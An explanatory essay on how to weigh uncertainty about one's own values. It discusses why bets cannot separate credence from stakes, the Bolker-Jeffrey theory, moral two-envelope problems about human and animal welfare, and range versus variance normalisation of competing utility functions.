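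The two descriptions still agree after the agent gets new evidence, even though the second updates probabilities that are not the agent's credences. Suppose the agent tastes a slice of apple and has a reaction whose probability is 0.8 under θ₁ and 0.2 under θ₂. In the first description, its credences change from 1/2 each to 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying these by the stakes of 1 and 2 gives 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2 to 1. In the second description, multiplying the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 by 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 0.267 and 0.133, which is also a ratio of 2 to 1.

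The agent now prefers the orange in both descriptions, by 1.4 to 1.2 in the first and by 1.17 to 1 in the second. The descriptions will keep agreeing however much evidence the agent gets, because Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities) multiplies each weight by a likelihood, and the agent can multiply by the stake before or after that step and get the same result.

The two descriptions give the reaction different initial probabilities. The credences give it a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the weights give it 0.4. We can't find out which is the agent's real opinion by offering it a ticket that pays a prize if the reaction occurs, because the agent would pay the same for the ticket under either description. Suppose the prize is worth 1 under both hypotheses in the first description. The ticket is then worth 0.5, or half the prize. In the second description,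 we have to halve the prize's value under θ₂. The prize is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/3, and the ticket is worth 1/3 × 0.8 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1/3, which is again half the prize.

### What an observer can learn from bets

Economists and philosophers already knew this problem from ordinary uncertainty about outcomes. Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage all hoped to learn what people believe from how they bet. For de Finetti, the probability someone gives an event is the price they think fair for a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. Houlding points out that the unit should be one of utility, so we need to know something about a person's values before we can measure their beliefs.

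Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that bets alone are not enough. Suppose that someone's choices fit the probabilities p(s) and a utility function u that is the same in every state. Let q(s) be any other probabilities, provided that both p(s) and q(s) are above zero in every state. Then

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(x)].

The choices therefore fit q(s) just as well if the person's utility for x in state s is the part in square brackets. The person still satisfies Savage's axioms, because the axioms are conditions on preferences between acts and those preferences haven't changed. Savage's theorem yields a unique set of probabilities only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention with no consequences for choice. *On the Uniqueness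 of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) gives axioms for people whose preferences do vary with the event, and the probabilities in its theory are not unique either.

Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, with bets in two currencies, say dollars and pounds. The sums are small enough for utility to be proportional to money. A pound will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between winning $2 if the event happens and winning $2 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But she must also be indifferent between winning £2 if the event happens and £1 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude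 that she gives it a probability of 1/3.

Ramsey's method starts with an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called "ethically neutral". Some later writers tried to identify such an event by the person's indifference between the two sides of a bet on it. Baccelli replies that this indifference also fits probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 with stakes of 2 and 1. To rule that out, we have to assume that the stakes are equal, which is what we wanted to find out.

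The assumption is harmless for many ordinary events. A pound is worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains. But value hypotheses are claims about how much things are worth, so we should expect the stakes to differ between them. Suppose someone pays extra for eggs from better-kept hens. She may think there is a 50% chance that a hen's suffering matters a little, or a 1% chance that it matters fifty times as much. She buys the same eggs in either case. Disagreements about the exchange rate between value hypotheses can therefore lead to the same choices as disagreements about their probabilities.

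### What would separate belief from stake

The economist Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely only when the person chooses that probability. Suppose that two states each have a probability of 1/2 if someone does nothing, and that she can change the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4 by making an effort. An observer can redescribe the first pair as 1/3 and 2/3 by multiplying the first probability by 2/3 and the second by 4/3, and adjusting her utilities to compensate. But the same multipliers turn 3/4 and 1/4 into 1/2 and 1/3, which don't add up to 1, so he can't use the new description for both acts.

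Baccelli proves more generally that the stakes must be equal and the probabilities unique if a person's acts lead to as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. He assumes that her utilities don't depend on the act and that influencing the states doesn't lower her utility, or lowers it by the same amount however she does it.

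He also shows that some people's beliefs are easier to identify because they don't maximise expected utility. For example, someone might have several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. She uses different probabilities for different acts, so the same argument can apply even if she can't influence the states. If someone maximises expected utility and can't influence the states, her bets still don't determine her probabilities.

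Drèze's method is of little use for value hypotheses because we can't influence whether they are true. No one can make it more likely that a hen's pain matters in the way a farmer can make a good harvest more likely. A person may be able to cultivate a taste for bananas, but that wouldn't affect which hypothesis about her present tastes is true.

Her answers to Houlding's questions about impossible gambles would be more useful. If she can say that an apple under θ₂ is as good as two apples under θ₁, an observer knows the stakes and can work out her credences from her choices. The observer could also ask how likely she thought the reaction to the slice of apple was. An answer of 50% would fit the first description and 40% the second. Robert Nau, a critic of Savage's approach, thinks true probability makes sense only as something people report in words. Economists who want to rely entirely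 on choices can't use any of these answers, but an agent that knows its own credences and has already set a common scale doesn't face this difficulty.

### Preferring a longer menu

Economists have also looked for signs of utility uncertainty in how people choose between menus. A person picks a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who never object to extra options and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either menu alone. He showed that such people choose as if uncertain about their future tastes.

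Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, builds on this work. In a working paper, Sadowski writes Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max u_s(x),

where s is a possible future taste, π(s) is its weight, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. The formula assumes that the person will know their taste when they pick an item. In the fruit example, a menu with only an apple is worth 1.5, and one with only an orange is worth 1.4. A menu with both is worth 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7, because the agent can take the orange under θ₁ and the apple under θ₂. An agent that was certain an apple was worth 1.5 would gain nothing from having the orange as well. A willingness to pay for the longer menu is therefore some evidence of utility uncertainty.

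Wanting to keep options open is not conclusive evidence of uncertainty about one's tastes. A shopper might want both fruits on the menu because the apples could turn out to be mouldy, which is uncertainty about outcomes. Kreps's formula would fit her choices too, because his theorem establishes only that she chooses as if she were uncertain about her tastes.

Even when the doubt is about taste, the weights in the formula need not be the person's beliefs. If we use weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and halve the utilities under θ₂, the three menus are worth 1, 0.93 and 1.13, two thirds of their original values. Dekel and colleagues point out that Kreps's theory doesn't even determine which set of future tastes the person has in mind.

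Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved the second of these problems by expanding the set of choices to include menus of lotteries. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, as a dieter might prefer one without cake. They showed that the set of possible future preferences is then essentially unique, and that its size measures how uncertain the person is about the future. Dekel and colleagues later found that two of the paper's three kinds of representation needed stronger axioms.

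We can know a person's possible future tastes without knowing how likely each one is. Each taste determines a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can replace a higher probability of a taste with larger utility differences under that taste. Sadowski notes that this is why the standard theories of flexibility can't separate tastes from beliefs. He proposes also observing how a person's choices between menus depend on objective states of the world.

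### The Bolker-Jeffrey theory

Savage gave probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that gives both to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. As Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. For instance, the swimmer might get cramp, and the utility of the swim already takes that possibility into account.

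In this theory, we can mix probability and utility in a further way. Bolker proved that if the probabilities P and utilities U represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

provided that ad − bc is greater than zero, that cU + d is positive for every proposition, and that the new probabilities add up to 1. If c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and U′ is an ordinary positive affine transformation of U. Otherwise, both change.

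In the fruit example, suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take the apple or the orange, since the theory assigns probabilities even to the agent's own acts. One permitted change makes each new probability proportional to the old probability times the old utility, and replaces each utility u with −1/u.

| | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
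| Apple, and θ₁ is true | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | −1 |
| Apple, and θ₂ is true | 0.25 | 2 | 0.34 | −0.5 |
| Orange, and θ₁ is true | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.24 | −0.71 |
| Orange, and θ₂ is true | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.24 | −0.71 |

Taking the apple now has a utility of −0.67 and taking the orange −0.71, so the agent still takes the apple. But its beliefs about θ, which originally didn't depend on its choice of fruit, now do. θ₂ has a probability of 2/3 if the agent takes the apple and 1/2 if it takes the orange, as if taking an apple were evidence that apples are valuable. This is a strange way to describe the agent, but its preferences fit this description as well as the original one.

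Moving stakes into probabilities is different from Bolker's transformation. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, the agent has preferences about what is true as well as about what to do, and Bolker's transformation preserves both. Before we moved the stake of θ₂ into its weight, the agent preferred learning "I get the apple and θ₂ is true", which was worth 2, to learning "I get the orange and θ₁ is true", which was worth 1.4. Afterwards, the first was worth 1 and the second was still worth 1.4, so the agent preferred to learn the second, although what it does stayed the same.

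Savage's theory rules out Bolker's extra transformations because it uses more preferences as data. The agent must rank every gamble, even an impossible one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it doesn't require people to consider such gambles, but as a result it determines their probabilities less precisely.

The extra freedom disappears if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit. The factor cU + d has to be positive for every proposition, which is then possible only when c is zero. Our change to the fruit example worked because all the utilities were positive. An outcome with a utility of −1 would have been given a negative probability.

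## Why can averaging utility functions give contradictory answers?

Rescaling payoffs and moving stakes into probabilities both require a common scale for the utility functions. Without one, an agent can average the same two functions in different ways and reach opposite decisions. Scott Garrabrant, the commenter whose reply to Leong used human and chicken lives, gave an example in which two equally natural averages differ by a factor of about 250,000.

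### Humans measured in chickens

In his reply to *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, Garrabrant considered two hypotheses, each with probability one half. A human life is worth the same as a chicken life under the first hypothesis and a million times as much under the second. To average the two, we need to pick a unit.

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average | A human is worth |
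|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the human at 1 | human 1, chicken 1 | human 1, chicken 0.000001 | human 1, chicken 0.5000005 | about 2 chickens |
| Fix the chicken at 1 | human 1, chicken 1 | human 1,000,000, chicken 1 | human 500,000.5, chicken 1 | about 500,000 chickens |

Suppose the agent can save either one human or a thousand chickens. In the first row, the chickens are worth about 500 times as much as the human. In the second, they are worth about 1/500 as much.

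Let r be the number of chickens that a human is worth. The second row's answer is the average of r, which is 500,000.5. The first row's answer is the reciprocal of the average of 1/r, which is 1/0.5000005, or about 2. If r is equally likely to be a or b, the second row's answer is 1 + (a − b)²/(4ab) times the first row's, so the two differ unless a and b are equal. Here they differ by a factor of about 250,000.

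Between the first row and the second, we multiplied the second hypothesis's utility function by a million. The same acts are still best under that hypothesis, but it has a million times as much influence on the average. An agent that kept the human at 1 would have to raise its probability for the second hypothesis from 50% to 99.9999% to get the same effect.

### The exchange-rate rule

We can work out exactly when the choice of unit matters. Suppose an agent gives probability p to θ₁ and 1 − p to θ₂. Act A is better than act B by d₁ under θ₁ and worse by d₂ under θ₂. Neither hypothesis comes with a unit, so the agent multiplies the first utility function by a positive number k₁ and the second by k₂ before it averages them. The expected utility of A minus that of B is then

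p × k₁ × d₁ − (1 − p) × k₂ × d₂.

A therefore wins if p × k₁ × d₁ is greater than (1 − p) × k₂ × d₂, which we can also write as

k₁/k₂ > (1 − p) × d₂ / (p × d₁).

Only the exchange rate k₁/k₂ matters, because multiplying both functions by the same positive number does not change the sign of the difference. Added constants, such as the 0.2 on the patient's scale, cancel out.

In Garrabrant's example, let A be saving the thousand chickens and B saving the human. If we first set a chicken's value to 1 under both hypotheses, d₁ is 1,000 − 1 = 999 and d₂ is 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000. The agent should save the chickens if k₁/k₂ is above 1,000. This ratio is 1 if the unit is a chicken and 1,000,000 if the unit is a human, so the agent should save the human in the first case and the chickens in the second.

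The exchange rate doesn't matter when the hypotheses don't disagree. An agent choosing between saving one human and one chicken should save the human at any exchange rate, since the human is worth as much as the chicken under the first hypothesis and more under the second. The agent needs one fewer exchange rate than it has hypotheses, so with a hundred hypotheses it needs ninety-nine.

A commenter in the thread thought the problem would disappear if the agent could say how much money it would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Another replied that this was "just normalizing on the dollar". The first commenter then said the real unit was effort, and ultimately the agent's own pleasure and pain. Either unit gives an exchange rate, but the rate is right only if the unit is worth the same under both hypotheses. This is plausible for a dollar the agent would otherwise spend on lunch,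 but much less so for one it would otherwise give to a hen sanctuary. Some philosophers instead set the rate by a general rule, such as giving every function the same range or variance.

### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, had already discussed the problem at length. In his main example, two elephants and a human are about to suffer the same pain, and we can spare either the elephants or the human. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) calls this the Two Elephants Case. We suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and we consider two views equally likely. On one, pain counts the same in every animal, and on the other, it counts in proportion to the animal's number of neurons.

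Under the first view, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human, and under the second it is half as good. Suppose the two views are equally likely. If we set the value of helping the human to 1 under both, helping the elephants is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average, so we should help the elephants. But if we set the value of helping the elephants to 1 under both, helping the human is worth 1.25 on average, so we should help the human.

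Tomasik also produces the reversal by rescaling one function directly. Let f₁ be the function that counts neurons and f₂ the one that treats every animal equally, where both assign the human a value of 1. The averages are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants. If we replace f₁ with 1,000 × f₁, they become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. There is no reason within f₁ to prefer either scale. Any multiplier above 2 reverses the ranking, because the elephants are ahead by 1 under f₂ and behind by only 0.5 under f₁.

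Tomasik contrasts this with a case in which only the facts are unknown. In that case, we have a single utility function, which measures pleasure by how many neurons fire per second in certain parts of the brain. We have studied human brains and call the result 1. We haven't studied elephants properly, and we think two elephants together are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. Their expected utility is 1.25, so we should favour them.

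Measuring in elephant units can't reverse this answer. The human would be worth 2 elephant units in one state and 0.5 in the other, but an elephant unit is worth 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the human is worth 1 in both once we convert back. We also can't multiply the utilities in just one of the states by 1,000, because a firing neuron would then count for 1,000 times as much there, which contradicts the utility function we started with.

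### The original two envelopes

Both of Tomasik's cases resemble a much older puzzle, the two-envelopes problem. According to *Rationality applied* (Hoffmann, 2022), it is about 35 years old and has led to at least 150 papers. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and may then swap. If yours contains M, the other seems equally likely to contain M/2 or 2M, which averages 1.25M. So it seems you should swap, but by the same reasoning you should then swap back.

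Shiller illustrates one common diagnosis with envelopes containing $10 and $20. If you hold the $20, swapping loses $10, and if you hold the $10, swapping gains $10, so the expected gain is zero. The calculation that gave 1.25M used "M" for both the $20 you hold when you lose and the $10 you hold when you gain, as if they were the same amount. Shiller doesn't claim that this resolves every version of the puzzle, especially those in which the envelopes could contain any amount, however large.

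Averaging the ratio would be right for someone with unusual preferences. Shiller imagines that Trish picks an envelope and Spencer cares only about how much he gets relative to her. He would rather have $2 when she has $1 than $500 when she has $1,000. Spencer should take the envelope Trish didn't pick, since he will get either half or twice as much as she does.

People who compare charities sometimes reason as if charities had Spencer's preferences, which is usually not the case. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two programmes that each produce either 1 or 1,000 units of value per dollar, with equal probability and independently of each other. The second programme is a thousand times as good as the first in a quarter of cases, equally good in half, and a thousandth as good in the rest. The average difference in value between them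 is zero, but the average ratio of the second programme's value to the first's is about 250, which seems like a strong reason to switch to the second.

In all these examples, we can find the mistake because both possibilities are measured in dollars. To get something like Garrabrant's problem, we would need envelopes in two currencies. Suppose that in one state your envelope contains one dollar and the other contains two, while in the other state yours contains two crowns and the other contains one. You know which envelope is better in each state, but if nobody exchanges dollars for crowns, you can't say whether the possible gain of a dollar outweighs the possible loss of a crown.

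Tomasik concludes that the moral version has no solution, and he would prefer to decide what to do by bargaining between the competing views. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops its own version of this approach.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Shiller's post, suggested using the geometric mean, which gives the same answer whichever unit we choose. The geometric mean of 1 and 1,000,000 is 1,000, and that of 1 and 0.000001 is 0.001, so a human is worth 1,000 chickens whether we measure in chickens or in humans. Shiller replied that no method can be right if it uses only the ratios. For example, the geometric mean values a human and a chicken together at more than the sum of their separate values. Together they are worth 2 chickens under the first hypothesis and 1,000,001 under the second, and the geometric mean of these is about 1,414.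 Valued separately, the human is worth 1,000 chickens and the chicken is worth 1, which add up to only 1,001.

### Do factual and moral cases divide cleanly?

Even when we are uncertain only about facts, knowing just the ratios between the values of our options can be too little information for averaging. This qualifies Tomasik's view that we may average over doubts about facts but not over doubts about values. Shiller gives the example of two charities, one that fights tuberculosis and one that removes lead from the environment. An oracle tells us that a donation to the first is either ten times as good as a donation to the second or half as good, with equal probability.

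If we were sure that the tuberculosis charity does 10 units of good, the lead charity would do either 1 or 20, which averages 10.5, so we should choose the lead charity. If we were sure instead that the lead charity does 1 unit, the tuberculosis charity would do either 10 or 0.5, which averages 5.25, so we should choose the tuberculosis charity. The oracle's statement is consistent with both assumptions, so we need to know how much good each charity does in each case. In this example, at least, we could learn this through more research.

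The second half of Tomasik's claim has exceptions too. Shiller describes hedonism, on which only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and "hedonism+", which also values personal autonomy. The two theories agree about how much pleasure and pain matter, and for the same reasons, so it is reasonable to say that a given pain is equally bad on both. We can then work out the value of autonomy from how much pain would be worth accepting for it under hedonism+. Inti compared her two views about eating fish in much the same way, by treating the missed meal as equally bad on both.

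This method favours theories on which more things are valuable. A commenter called Linch pointed out that a theory on which virtue mattered 10,000 times as much as pleasure could outweigh hedonism even if the agent thought the theory very unlikely. Shiller accepted this and suggested that anyone who dislikes the result should stop maximising expected value across moral theories.

It can also be hard to say which kind of doubt a person has, as it was for the shopper at the egg counter. An elephant's neuron count could affect how intensely it suffers or how much its suffering matters. Shiller also reports a suggestion by Tomasik and Carl Shulman that the physical facts may not determine which states count as suffering. If they are right, someone could know everything about an insect's nervous system and still have to make a moral judgement about whether to call its state pain.

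Checking whether something has the same known value under every hypothesis is a better way to tell if averaging will give contradictory answers than asking whether the uncertainty is factual or moral. In Tomasik's factual case, firing neurons met this condition because the utility function assigned them a fixed value. Pain meets it when the hypotheses are hedonism and hedonism+.

### Human experience as the unit

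*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (Michael St. Jules, 19 February 2024) argues that human experience meets this condition in most comparisons between humans and animals. We know how bad our own pain is by having it, and we would not think it any less bad if we learned that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. Water didn't become more important to people when chemists found out that it was H₂O. Theories of consciousness try to explain experiences that we already value, so when we ask how much a chicken matters, we are asking how much of the same thing it has, which is mostly a factual question.

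On this view, we should fix the value of a human and average over the possible values of a chicken. St. Jules uses an example from Holden Karnofsky, in which chickens are equally likely to matter 1% as much as humans or not at all. A chicken is then worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is not. If we instead fixed the value of a chicken and averaged over the possible values of a human, the average would be infinite or undefined, because no number of chickens equals a human if chickens are worth nothing.

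St. Jules admits that human experience supplies more than one possible unit. We might think it equally likely that a certain pain is half or twice as bad as failing to get something we want. If we use the pain as the unit, the frustrated desire is on average 1.25 times as bad as the pain, but if we use the frustrated desire as the unit, the pain is on average 1.25 times as bad as the frustrated desire. He recommends doing a separate calculation with each unit, then deciding between the results by a method that doesn't compare theories.

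*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* raises a related objection. Its author gives money to save human lives mainly because people want to go on living, and thinks that much of the reason for doing so would disappear if hedonism were true. The value of a human life would therefore differ greatly between hedonism and other views. The post illustrates this with the following values, where hedonism is as likely to be true as false:

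| | Hedonism is true | Hedonism is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Animal welfare | 500 | 1 | 250.5 |

Global health wins here. If we instead fixed the value of global health at 1 in both columns, animal welfare would be worth 500 in one and 0.001 in the other, and would win on average by about 250 to 1. We can't assume that a human life has the same value on every moral theory. But the table also assumes a common scale, on which 1,000 in one column is worth twice as much as 500 in the other.

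When a reader asked about these figures, Shiller questioned the 1 for animal welfare. Someone who rejects hedonism because they think flourishing also matters may still agree with hedonists about how bad pain is. Animal welfare would then be worth 500 in both columns, and its average of 500 would be only slightly below the 500.5 for global health. The result depends on whether rejecting hedonism means caring less about pain or caring about other things too.

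### Rethink Priorities' moral weights

Shiller's post defended the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much various farmed animals can suffer or flourish compared with humans. The researchers combined several theories about what counts as evidence of these capacities. For example, one uses brain size and another uses how strongly an animal avoids harm. Since the theories give different ratios between species, averaging them might seem to raise Tomasik's problem.

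Shiller gives two reasons why it doesn't. The project assumes hedonism throughout, so its theories agree about what matters but disagree about which facts are evidence of intense experience. Every theory also assigns 0 to not existing as a being with welfare and 1 to a human's capacity for welfare, and two fixed points are enough to determine a scale. Like St. Jules, Shiller appeals to introspection to justify fixing the human value, since learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering wouldn't make a migraine hurt any more or less.

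This is a good defence of the project's arithmetic, as long as its theories are about evidence. Shiller mentions one exception, a model based on "higher" and "lower" pleasures that the project justified on moral grounds, but says removing it would barely change the results. Hedonism is a larger assumption. Shiller concedes that many people reject it, but defends it as tractable and close enough to the truth to be useful. A reader who rejects it still has to decide how to compare the project's figures with everything else they value.

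### Aliens with the same method

Other critics objected to using human experience as the unit at all. In the comments on Shiller's post, a user called titotal imagined humans and aliens meeting in space. An accident sends one member of each crew drifting away, and there is time to rescue only one. Everyone agrees that a being's importance is proportional to its number of neurons. The humans think there is a 50% chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected number of neurons is therefore 3.025 times a human's, so the humans would rescue the alien. The aliens reason the same way about the human and would rescue the human.

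The situation is symmetrical, so titotal concluded that the method must be wrong, and that it is probably wrong for chickens too. Shiller replied that each side has direct evidence only of its own experience, and that people with different evidence can reasonably disagree.

Lukas Finnveden extended the objection with a case in which averaging leads to a predictable loss. Someone has forgotten what pleasure and pain are like. She thinks an alien's experiences may be worth half as much as a human's, the same, or twice as much. She has no reason to favour either species, so she agrees to help a human instead of an alien in return for a penny. Then she has some human experiences. Whatever they are like, she takes them as her unit, calculates that the alien's experiences are worth more on average, and pays two pennies to help the alien instead. She could have known in advance that she would end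 up a penny poorer.

Shiller answered that reasonable starting probabilities would prevent this. Suppose she knows that one species' experiences are worth 1 and the other's 2. If she learns that human experiences are worth 2, the alien's must be worth 1, and she should keep helping the human. Her starting probabilities would have to be peculiar for the alien's experiences to remain equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as a human's, whatever she discovers. She might already have thought that aliens could have more valuable experiences than any human, or have given every possible value a probability of zero.

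Finnveden agreed that this would solve the problem, but pointed out that nobody does it. People would have to estimate how intense experience was likely to be before consulting their own, and anyone who then found theirs surprisingly intense would have to treat that as evidence that humans matter more relative to animals. He suspected that no one had tried because there are no common units in which to make such an estimate.

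St. Jules answered differently in the same discussion, arguing that we have never been in the position of the person who forgot everything, because we have always understood suffering through our own. A human who always uses human units has no reason to accept the first penny and so can't lose the second. This protects the agent from a predictable loss, but it makes the exchange rate depend on who calculates it. Two species could agree about all the physical facts, care equally about everyone's suffering, and still disagree about whom to rescue.

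## Can a common scale be found without choosing it arbitrarily?

The humans and the aliens would agree about whom to rescue if they could work out an exchange rate from the utility functions alone, using a rule that doesn't depend on who applies it. Several such rules exist, but they often give different rates, and each rule's rate depends on which outcomes or options we count. Other proposals take the exchange rate from the agent's own preferences, or from something the hypotheses have in common.

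### The same best and worst outcomes

Computer scientists met this problem when they designed programs to make decisions for a user. If the user's utility function is uncertain, the program can average over the possible functions, which Boutilier (2003) calls maximising "expected expected utility". He warns that the program's decisions will depend on how we represent each function. His method avoids this by requiring all the candidate functions to have the same best and worst outcomes. We can then set the best to 1 and the worst to 0 in every function, which fixes all the other values.

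This condition excludes even a simple reversal of taste. If the only outcomes are an apple and a banana, and we don't know which the user prefers, the best outcome under one hypothesis is the worst under the other. We could add outcomes she would rank best and worst either way, such as winning a fortune and being in severe pain. But we would then assume that the gap between those two matters equally under both hypotheses.

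Garrabrant's hypotheses about humans and chickens can meet the condition. Suppose that one human and a thousand chickens are in danger. Under both hypotheses, the best outcome is that they all survive and the worst is that none do. If we set the values of these outcomes to 1 and 0, saving only the human is worth 1/1,001 under the first hypothesis and 1,000/1,001 under the second. Saving only the chickens is worth 1,000/1,001 under the first and 1/1,001 under the second. An agent that thinks the hypotheses equally likely should therefore be indifferent between saving the human and saving the chickens.

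Now suppose we also count outcomes in which another 999,000 chickens survive, although the agent can do nothing to help them. With a chicken as the unit, the best outcome is now worth 1,000,001 under the first hypothesis and 2,000,000 under the second. The exchange rate k₁/k₂ falls from 1,000 to about 2. The agent should therefore save the human, but only because we counted chickens that it cannot help.

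Range normalisation is more flexible because it gives every function the same distance between its highest and lowest values, even if different outcomes have those values. It therefore works for the apple and the banana. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories, as a way of treating them equally.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that range normalisation doesn't treat theories equally. In their example, Sophie can save her family from a murderer by telling a lie. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible world contains ten billion happy lives and the worst contains ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If her family has four members and each life saved counts as one happy life,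 saving them covers about one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Lying covers the whole of the other theory's range. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

### The same spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which uses all the values of a function instead of only the highest and lowest. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. We divide each function by its standard deviation so that all the functions have the same spread.

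The two rules can disagree even in a small example:

| | A | B | C | D | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ (credence 0.48) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| θ₂ (credence 0.52) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both functions already have a range of 1, so range normalisation does not change them. A is worth 0.48, and B and C are worth 0.52 each, so the agent should choose B or C. Under variance normalisation, A is worth 0.48/0.43 = 1.11, and B and C are worth 0.52/0.5 = 1.04, so the agent should choose A.

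For a given range, the standard deviation is greatest when half the values are at each end, as they are under θ₂, so variance normalisation gives θ₂ less weight. It also gives less weight to Sophie's absolutist theory, which puts nearly every act into one of two classes. It gives more weight to the utilitarian function because, under that function, most of her options have similar values, far from either extreme.

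The case for variance rests on what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. A function that gives every option the same value has no influence, so we can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function that does this. If we treat the four values of θ₁ as coordinates, the nearest such point is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance of √(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = 0.87. The distance for θ₂ is 1. These distances are twice the standard deviations, and the two are proportional for any fixed number of options, so functions with equal distances have equal variances.

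The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the gaps between coordinates without squaring them, the distances are 1 and 2, and A wins by more. If we count only the largest gap, both distances are 0.5. This is equivalent to range normalisation, and B or C wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the ordinary distance is the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that it isn't obviously the right one.

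Their second argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent's credence is divided among hypotheses, and we give a little extra to one of them. This changes the agent's choice between two options only if they were nearly tied. The chance that they were close enough is proportional to the difference in their value under that hypothesis. If the choice does change, the gain under the hypothesis equals that difference, so the expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. Adding up the squares for every pair of options gives 3 for θ₁ and 4 for θ₂, and their variances are in the same ratio. Equalising only the chance of changing the choice would give a different rule, based on the average difference between two options.

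These are good arguments for variance if we already want every hypothesis to have an equal say. One objection is that a theory can't be treated unfairly, as a person can, and that most decisions may matter more under some theories than under others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also want to prevent a theory with a tiny credence from dominating our decisions because its stakes are enormous, and a rule can do that whether or not it describes a real comparison.

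### Adding an option

In the four-option example, B and C are equally good under both hypotheses. If we remove C, the functions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have the same variance, and B wins. A wins in the original example only because the agent has two equally good ways of doing what is best under θ₂.

We can also reverse the result by adding options. Suppose we add a duplicate of A, or an option E that is worth 0 under θ₁ and −1 under θ₂:

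| Options | A, by range | B, by range | A, by variance | B, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| The same, and a duplicate of A | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| The same four, and E | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

The duplicate makes A lose under variance normalisation. Range normalisation is unaffected by duplicates but is sensitive to extreme options. Including E, which no one would choose, doubles the range of θ₂, which halves B's normalised value and makes A win.

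If we apply any of these rules separately to each decision, the agent can end up choosing in circles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories and three options:

| | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | C, then B, then A |
| S | 0.3 | A, then C, then B |
| T | 0.3 | B, then A, then C |

When only two options are available, each theory's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A and C beats B, each by 0.7 to 0.3, but A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

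Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore want to set the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face, with each decision weighted by how likely it was before the agent had any evidence. This also allows a decision about a lie to have high stakes for a Kantian and low stakes for a utilitarian. But hardly anyone could say how a particular lie compares with all the options they might ever have had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that they are describing which choice is correct, not necessarily a method people could follow.

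### Outcomes or strategies?

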